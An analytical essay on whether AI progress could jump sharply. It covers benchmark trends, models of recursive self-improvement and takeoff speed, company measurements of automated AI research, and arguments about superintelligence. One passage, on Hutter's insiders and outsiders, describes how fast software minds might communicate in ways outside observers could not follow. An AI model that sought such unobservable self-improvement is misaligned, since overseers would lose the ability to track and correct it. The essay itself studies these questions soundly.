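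Applying the Elo conversion to ARC-AGI-3 gives a gain of about 770 points in the four months to July and 240 in the next six weeks, or 170 to 200 points a month in both periods. That is far faster than in chess, but there is no sudden step. The calculation is rough because it uses only three scores from two companies, and the score also depends on how efficiently a model plays.

Test designers add to the effect by choosing tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark nearly always start close to zero. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. While ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to 63%, the Epoch index rose by about 8 points, close to its usual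 six-month gain.

An average over many tests could still hide a real jump in an ability that few of them measure, such as learning the rules of a new game. It is also hard to say when a model has reached the human level on such a test, because its score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's figure of 62.7% comes from its standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working notes.

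### Task horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it has no maximum score and is measured in human working time. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which supports a change of slope that year, although six months later than the bend in the index.

METR's current tasks can't show how time horizons have changed since the spring of 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the best models would have reached about 45 hours by September. But so few of the tasks are long that the results would look much the same if horizons had jumped to 200 hours or slowed down at 20.

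Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR needs skilled people to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Small modelling choices also affect the estimates. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That is much smaller than a doubling, but it could obscure the exact date of a bend in the trend or the size of a modest jump.

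## AI that does AI research

People did nearly all AI research for most of the period the benchmarks cover, so the scores can't show what happens once machines do it. Many who expect a threshold near the human level expect it at that point. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which might then find savings the earlier model had missed.

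"Recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. METR (2026) observed in a July research note that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into the development of models, and others only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, a stage the company says it has not reached. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement began when engineers first used computers to design chips, so if there is a threshold, it must lie in the strength of the feedback.

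### Fermi's pile

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, stopping several times. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, except after the last, when it kept rising. Each pull had raised k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When k is below 1, a single stray neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + ..., or 1/(1 − k), neutrons in all, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

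That day k reached about 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes. Doubling at that value takes about 1,155 neutron generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The average was that long only because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge seconds after the fission that causes them. If every generation had taken a thousandth of a second, the count would have doubled in about one second. k determines whether a chain reaction grows, but the speed of growth depends just as much on the time per generation.

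In the analogy, neutrons stand for improvements to an AI, and k is the number of further improvements that each one makes possible.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

When Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, Yudkowsky used Fermi's nuclear pile to explain his view. He said that evolution's method had stayed almost the same while it shaped brains, and that human brains had hardly changed while people developed science. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would be different, because its discoveries would improve the mind making them. He expected this loop either to stall or to accelerate so sharply that the AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff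 keyhole".

Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread from one group to another. Tools already help make better tools throughout the economy, and no single group has kept the gains to itself. He imagined a company called UberTool, which seeks investment by claiming to have found a set of tools that improve one another so well that it will soon outgrow everyone else. Investors would be right to doubt this claim. Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to use better tools to build better tools. The laboratory's inventions spread widely, but it did not outgrow everyone else.

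Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse doesn't improve the brain of the person who uses it. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how much stronger the loop would be for an AI.

Like Yudkowsky, Hanson thought that machine intelligence could make the economy double in weeks or months, in line with his sequence of growth modes. He mainly disputed that one project, starting small, could do this by itself. Events since 2008 partly support each of them. Much as Hanson would have expected, rival AI companies have stayed within months of one another and borrow one another's methods. Their models also learned from text written by millions of people, which fits his view too. But a single general design now handles language, programming and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a large collection of specialised tools.

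In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky restated the question in terms of investment. An AI uses its thinking to improve its algorithms or obtain more hardware, which makes it better at thinking, and it reinvests that gain in further improvements. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, the process sustains itself, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission causes more than one other on average. The return may change over time, so an AI's self-improvement might accelerate for a while and then stall. Yudkowsky treated this as a research problem and proposed comparing possible curves of returns with the history of hominids, chess programs and computer chips.

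### The loop on fixed hardware

Economists have since defined the return in a way they can try to measure. Returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency (how much useful work a given computer does) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research done in a day.

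If r = 0.7, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, before efficiency doubles. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long as the last. If r = 1.2, cumulative research only has to grow 1.78-fold, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The table gives the results in months if the first doubling takes a year.

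| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16.2 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 3rd | 21.7 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 4th | 29.3 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 5th | 39.4 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 10th | 174 | 12 | 4.2 |
| First ten together | 642 | 120 | 75 |

A thousandfold gain in efficiency therefore takes more than fifty years at r = 0.7 and a little over six at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2 the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into nine years and two months. (In the growth equation used earlier, p = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 is the same critical value as p = 1.)

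Passing the critical value doesn't by itself make growth sudden. If the first doubling takes a year, growth would take two and a half years to reach infinity even if r were 4. A runaway lasting weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky imagined, would also require a first doubling that takes days or less.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1. All these figures come from periods when people did the research, and they may not hold when machines do it.

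### The time round the loop

The calculation above leaves out the time a company needs to design, train and test each model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time, by analogy with neutrons, in a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026. He covers the case already described, in which every round takes at least some minimum time, and also works out what happens when the generation time keeps shrinking.

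Suppose the n-th round of improvement takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to the AI's capability. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, only if two things are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If the n-th round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the n-th round adds only 1/n.

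Putting numbers into Ord's two examples shows that calling growth "singular" reveals little about its speed. In the first, which has no singularity, capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. It starts at 1, rises to 2, 8 and then 2,048, and after just over two years has more than 600 digits. In the second, capability becomes infinite after about a century, but grows extremely slowly until then. The first process is therefore much more worrying over the next decade.

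The result is more useful as a guide to what can speed up. Ord gives examples of loops that would take decades, such as replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines, and others that take months, such as designing a better way to train a model. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but the model inside stays the same, so he expects those gains to run out quickly. In the table above, the twentieth doubling at r = 1.2 takes about six weeks. If a training cycle can't get that short, each new model has to bring several doublings, or growth settles into an exponential.

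Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times. He also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because even if the curve of progress kept the same shape, research that ran ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Capability and efficiency

Many models of AI research treat labour as interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading researcher. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible. He therefore distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

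If efficiency alone improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but people still have to do the rest, and everything waits for them. On Tadepalli's main assumptions, even unlimited computing power can speed up research only by this factor:

limit = (1/share of tasks left to people)^2.56

The limit is about 6 when people do half of the tasks and about 370 when they do a tenth. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not increase. The slower kind of progress therefore limits the long-run rate, and acceleration can sustain itself only if the return on each kind is above 1.

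Tadepalli estimates the return on research effort from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required.

The share of research that AI can do is harder to observe, so he infers it from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed much like those of METR's 96 test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Because the model holds hardware fixed, he counts only the part of this progress that came from better software, which he puts at 46%. This gives a return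 on capability of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for noisy historical data.

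Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency improves. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science exam has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year. But another of his sources, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies that efficiency improves by about 9% a year. At that rate, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

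The evidence for a high return on capability is also weaker than it looks. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with a clear test of success, and an AI that could finish all of them might still choose bad research projects. On the other hand, the model can represent AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as cheaper work on the same tasks. It also keeps the human share of tasks above zero, so it can't describe fully automated research. Because its equations are continuous, it predicts infinite growth whenever both returns exceed 1. Ord's argument about generation times gives good reason to reject that prediction.

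### Chips and experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and this may be the best objection to a runaway driven by software alone. Automated researchers can propose many training methods quickly, but the methods still have to be tested. According to an Epoch AI estimate, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and nearly all the rest went to experiments and other trial training. If research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, extra researchers soon run out of computing power to test their ideas. The limit is looser if better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to use changes in prices to measure which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

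Some improvements also work only on large machines. In one analysis cited by Tadepalli, algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 depended on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate what this could mean with an extreme formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

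capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, after which no discovery helps until the company buys more computers. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers looked for methods that suited larger machines because their companies have been buying more computers every year, and might have found other methods if the supply of computers had been fixed.

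AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. The total computing power needed falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect the largest ones where results are easy to check. They separately describe an acceleration confined to narrow abilities, such as optimising code, which might not affect most of the economy.

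More capable AI brings in money that pays for more chips, so the supply of hardware isn't fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the research loop. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The result shows that two loops together can be strong enough to produce a singularity when neither is alone, but it assumes that software research is already automated. The economic loop also has a much longer generation time, because factories and power stations take longer to build than software takes to write.

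### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In September 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate how close the research loop is to its critical strength. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress keeps speeding up without any increase in people or computers. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

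Progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency leads to enough extra research to more than double efficiency again. The return to research is set at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Based on Epoch's data, doubling efficiency should add about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

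The actual gain per point is the least certain of the three numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had good evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic later reported that its engineers believed an early version of Claude Mythos made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, which would put the loop at about 60% of its critical strength.

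This is a rough calculation, and in METR's July note, two of the paper's authors called the estimates "very loose". An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and the authors expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The authors concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

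### Measurements from inside the companies

In September, Anthropic published the most direct measure of automated research. It divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time people spent on each, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. The figures are self-reported and Anthropic released only totals, so outsiders can't check them.

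The share of tasks has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude had fully automated 26% of the tasks and people did the rest unaided, Tadepalli's formula would limit the research speedup to a factor of about 2.2, however many copies of Claude were running. Claude does not yet do that 26% unsupervised, though it also helps people with much of the remaining work.

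Other evidence comes from surveys. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that month and objected that the company's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to support its conclusions.

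Gains in individual productivity also differ from gains in the overall pace of research. When Anthropic reported the fourfold gain, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the fourfold figure, but argues that making research labour about five times faster would be enough to double progress. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so the same survey result could mean a modest change or a dramatic one.

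Researchers have long been divided about how far the feedback might go. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 53% of the AI researchers asked gave at least an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The survey's version of the argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In a smaller METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, a measure of AI progress that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median chance of 8%.

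### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. It reported no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

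This is stronger evidence than the surveys, because it rests on benchmark scores and METR reached its own conclusions. It also shows a change that doesn't appear in the best public scores on Epoch's index, which rose at about the same rate throughout the period. METR included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The case for a change of growth regime therefore depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

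Anthropic also withheld much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

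Staff with access to the best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham's calculation, a real doubling would put the feedback loop above its critical strength if the newer model was less than about 4.5 index points better. But if Anthropic's index rises in step with Epoch's, 1.9 times the earlier pace is about 28 points a year, so a gain of 4.5 points would take about two months. Even taken at face value, the answers probably imply that the loop is still below its critical strength.

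A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Fermi's pile multiplied stray neutrons even before it went critical, by a factor of two when k was 0.5. A research loop below its critical strength would likewise amplify the progress that comes from adding staff and computers, and Anthropic kept adding both during the year METR studied. At 60% of critical strength, the amplification would eventually reach 2.5 times, more than METR measured. Testing whether the acceleration sustains itself would require holding staff and computers constant and seeing whether progress still speeds up. No AI company has reported trying this.

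## Whether minds beyond ours would differ in kind

A self-sustaining research loop might still produce only faster versions of minds like ours. The strongest claim about superintelligence is that beyond some point minds can understand things ours never could. Vinge suggested this by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. A machine could surpass us in speed, in the number of copies running at once or in the quality of its thought, but only better quality would leave us, like the dog, unable to understand some of what it understands.

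### What a patient institution could match

A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. An institution could do as much in a thousand years if each generation passed on what it had learned, but in a war or a commercial race somebody would need the answer sooner. Speed could therefore be decisive even if the faster mind never had a thought that we couldn't have.

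Institutions can match many copies of an AI by hiring more people, but only up to a point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, which makes about 11, rounded down to 10. After ten more years at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies of an AI for each one it can run today. That is more than the number of people alive, and the copies, unlike new staff, would need no training.

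Extra copies of a mind can't always replace speed. If a tenth of a project has to be done one step at a time and the rest can be divided evenly, a thousand workers finish the project just under ten times as fast as one worker. A single worker sped up a thousandfold finishes it a thousand times as fast.

Even with equal time and numbers, a mind of higher quality might see a pattern in fewer examples, or form a concept that nobody in a human institution would ever think of. Institutions do overcome some individual limits. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. It fills tens of thousands of pages, and probably nobody has held all of it in mind, but somebody understood each part. If an idea had to fit into one mind all at once and was too big for any human mind, more time and staff wouldn't help.

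### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asked whether an explosion in computing speed would also be an explosion in intelligence. He imagined software minds ("insiders") living in a virtual world and ordinary humans watching from outside. What each group would notice depends on how the insiders use their extra computing power.

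If a whole virtual world sped up evenly, its inhabitants would notice only that the universe outside seemed to slow down. In Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last by the outside clock, but always two years by the digital researchers' own clock. After ten doublings, the researchers have lived through twenty years of steady exponential progress, much like Moore's law, while the people outside are a day and a half from a finite-time singularity.

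If the extra power goes into adding minds, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society may invent things faster, and it might become more intelligent as a whole. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but he is unsure how far that effect can grow.

The insiders could also speed up their minds without speeding up their surroundings. They would then have longer to think about each observation, so they should make better decisions. But they would also receive less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that thinking can extract only so much from a limited supply of facts.

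Outsiders could record the virtual world and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind until their recording equipment could no longer keep up. By then the activity might look like noise, because efficient minds would compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message has no pattern to distinguish it from random digits. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be impossible to observe from inside or outside the virtual world.

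That conclusion applies to outsiders who try to follow the insiders' thinking, but they could judge the results instead. If the insiders sent out a cure for a disease or a short proof of a famous conjecture, outsiders could test it without knowing how it was found. A result that passed would be good evidence of great ability, although it wouldn't show whether the ability came from speed or from better thought.

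Hutter treats intelligence as more than speed. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. He finds it plausible that machines could stand above us in the same way, but he admits that nobody can pinpoint what makes the difference, so we can't infer from the comparison whether another such step exists. He also allows that obstacles might stop the growth early. The outcome would then be less like a singularity and "more as a phase transition à la Hanson", by which he means a shift to a faster growth regime.

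### A measure with a ceiling

Intelligence might have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), anyone can learn to play perfectly, so a supercomputer can only play faster. Perfect play in chess would take far too much computation, so programs can approach the limit without reaching it.

Hutter and Shane Legg extended this idea to all tasks in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each agent π a score:

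Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An environment here is a world together with a goal. V is the total reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes twenty bits, about one millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1.

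Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest possible weighted average score across environments, although other agents can do better in particular ones. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the best expected long-term reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores when the information is likely to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

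No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate all its choices. Programs can approximate it ever more closely, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

AIXI's existence doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because people may be far below the ceiling it sets. Hutter thinks we probably are, though he can't rule out that we are already close. He also suggests that tiny differences in score near the top might decide which agents survive. Rescaling a score I as 1/(1 − I) would create one of Ord's coordinate singularities as I approached 1, but Hutter doubts that intelligence itself would really explode.

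A continuous score does not rule out a jump either. Density is also continuous, but water's density drops abruptly when it boils. Agents with every intermediate score might be possible in principle without appearing as engineers add computing power. However, Legg's prediction theorem suggests that there are many small steps to take, since for any program, a slightly more complex one can predict a sequence the first gets wrong.

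AIXI differs from us in kind because it can do something that no computable process can. But if all physical processes are computable, as Hutter assumes, AIXI differs in the same way from every machine that anyone could build, so this difference doesn't distinguish superintelligent machines from people.

The score may also miss differences that matter to us. Mastering one environment that takes a thousand bits to describe adds at most 10^−301 to the total. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, switching languages can change a weight by a factor of up to about 10^30, which could reverse the ranking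 of two agents.

### Four routes along a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with others, uses their score informally to describe a continuum from AGI, at the level of the median person, through superintelligence to AIXI. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, even if the experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, and must finish about ten times sooner. The limit on technology prevents the experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

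With 30,000 experts, this standard amounts to completing 300,000 years of skilled work in one year. A system could meet it just by running fast and in many copies. Genewein and colleagues accept this, and find it hard to argue that billions of fast human-level AIs would fall short of superintelligence. Their definition therefore requires much greater ability, but not a different kind of mind.

They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once: larger models with more data and computing power, fundamentally new algorithms, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement. AIs could improve themselves by redesigning their software, by building up a body of knowledge for their successors, as humans do through culture, or by specialising and using the resources they save to support further specialists.

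The paper also lists seven frictions, and leaves open whether each would stop progress or merely slow it.

| Friction | How it might slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations and data generated by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | The current approach can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
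| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Direct interaction with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Tests built by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

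As an example of research getting harder, the paper cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that reaching the human level would cause one great change. They think a series of transformations is more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. Their continuum is weak evidence for this view, because it follows from their choice of measure. They leave open whether greater scale will bring sudden improvements in quality.

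### The case that people are universal reasoners

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following a program's instructions one at a time. If thinking is computation, a person could in principle work through any thought a machine could have, and machines could surpass people only in speed and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for the related conclusion that people can understand anything that can be explained.

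On this view, a dog's limits are a poor guide to ours. People can follow written instructions and a dog can't, however long it lives, so the decisive threshold lies between other animals and humans. Kurzweil put his critical value in roughly the same place.

The remaining differences in speed and memory could be enormous. Kurzweil estimates that matching a brain takes 10^16 calculations per second. A person doing one calculation per second by hand would need about 300 million years to reproduce one second of that activity. The world's eight billion people, dividing the work perfectly, would need two weeks.

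A more serious weakness is that someone can follow a procedure without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing a word of the language. The earliest electronic computers were also universal apart from their limited memory, and they understood nothing. Universality means a person could eventually reproduce a superintelligence's answers, but might have no idea why they were right.

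### The case for closed minds

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for the opposite view, that a kind of mind may be unable to form certain concepts. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, for example. McGinn suggested that people might likewise be unable to grasp how brains produce consciousness.

Closure could be permanent if the philosopher Jerry Fodor was right about how concepts are learned. He held that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it, and that a learner can form hypotheses only out of concepts already available. If the new concept is a combination of those, the learner could already express it, and if it isn't, the learner can't state the hypothesis to be tested. Learning therefore can't increase the range of ideas a mind can express. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi,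 2025) compares this to writing programs in Python, which never lets the language express anything it couldn't express before.

The argument leads to closure only if our innate concepts fall short. The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi doubt that people have any expressive power left to gain. A few simple operations are enough for universal computation if they can be combined without limit, so even a small stock of innate concepts might be enough.

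However, they stress that human thought has severe practical limits. An idea might be expressible in human concepts but need a definition with a million parts. Better notation can sometimes make such an idea manageable. Multiplying large numbers is awkward in Roman numerals, but schoolchildren do it routinely in Arabic numerals. But nobody has shown that every long definition has an equivalent short enough for people to use.

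*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems, defining an alien concept as one that a machine relies on and people could never understand. It contrasts this possibility with the conjecture that people could understand the machine's concepts given enough time, concise explanations and tools to aid memory. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can show that a concept isn't alien by explaining it. Failing to explain a concept is much weaker evidence that it is alien, since a better explanation might come later. Go players have already learned new moves from superhuman programs, which slightly favours the conjecture, though Go is a narrow domain with fixed rules.

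The 2026 preprint *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* claims that superintelligence is a separate phase of mental activity. It argues that language can express only a small part of a mind's state at any moment, and that a superintelligence would work directly with the whole. But a limit on how much language can express at once only slows communication. A speaker who could convey ten numbers at a time could describe a recorded state of a million numbers in 100,000 steps. The listener would need time and a good memory, so this argument doesn't establish a difference in kind.

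Closure might also affect machines. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AI trained on human writing inherits our concepts and can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models, all written before Newton. They may be right, but no single person in Newton's day would have got there either. People took more than two centuries, and had experiments to guide them. A fairer test would let many copies of the model make observations and build on one another's work.

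### An uneven profile

All these arguments place minds below, at or above the human level. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale for ranking minds this way would depend on arbitrary choices. Like Legg and Hutter, they describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but they see no correct way to list all the goals and environments or to decide how much each should count.

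Suppose an AI scores 160 in mathematics and 40 in handling objects, while a typical person scores 100 in both. If the two skills count equally, the AI averages 100 and is at the human level. It averages 130 if mathematics counts three times as much as handling objects, and 70 if the weights are reversed. If the AI gains ten points a year in both skills, the date when it passes the human level differs by six years between these last two weightings.

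Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that "human level" is a shifting standard, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. They also ask why humans, rather than apes, should be the standard for general intelligence. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans are.

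The Legg–Hutter score is an attempt to supply the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say can't be found. But the score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, so it doesn't fully answer their objection. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have uneven abilities, but keep the continuum as a rough guide.

The objection most weakens the idea of a transition at the human level, because that level is not a single point. A jump in many abilities at once could still occur, and it would show up under any reasonable weighting. A system that beat people at every task would rank above us under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds and machines work differently.

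A difference in kind concerns whether a mind can ever grasp a particular idea, so it does not require an overall scale of intelligence. A machine might have concepts that we could never form while lacking some of ours. The two minds would then differ in kind without either ranking above the other.
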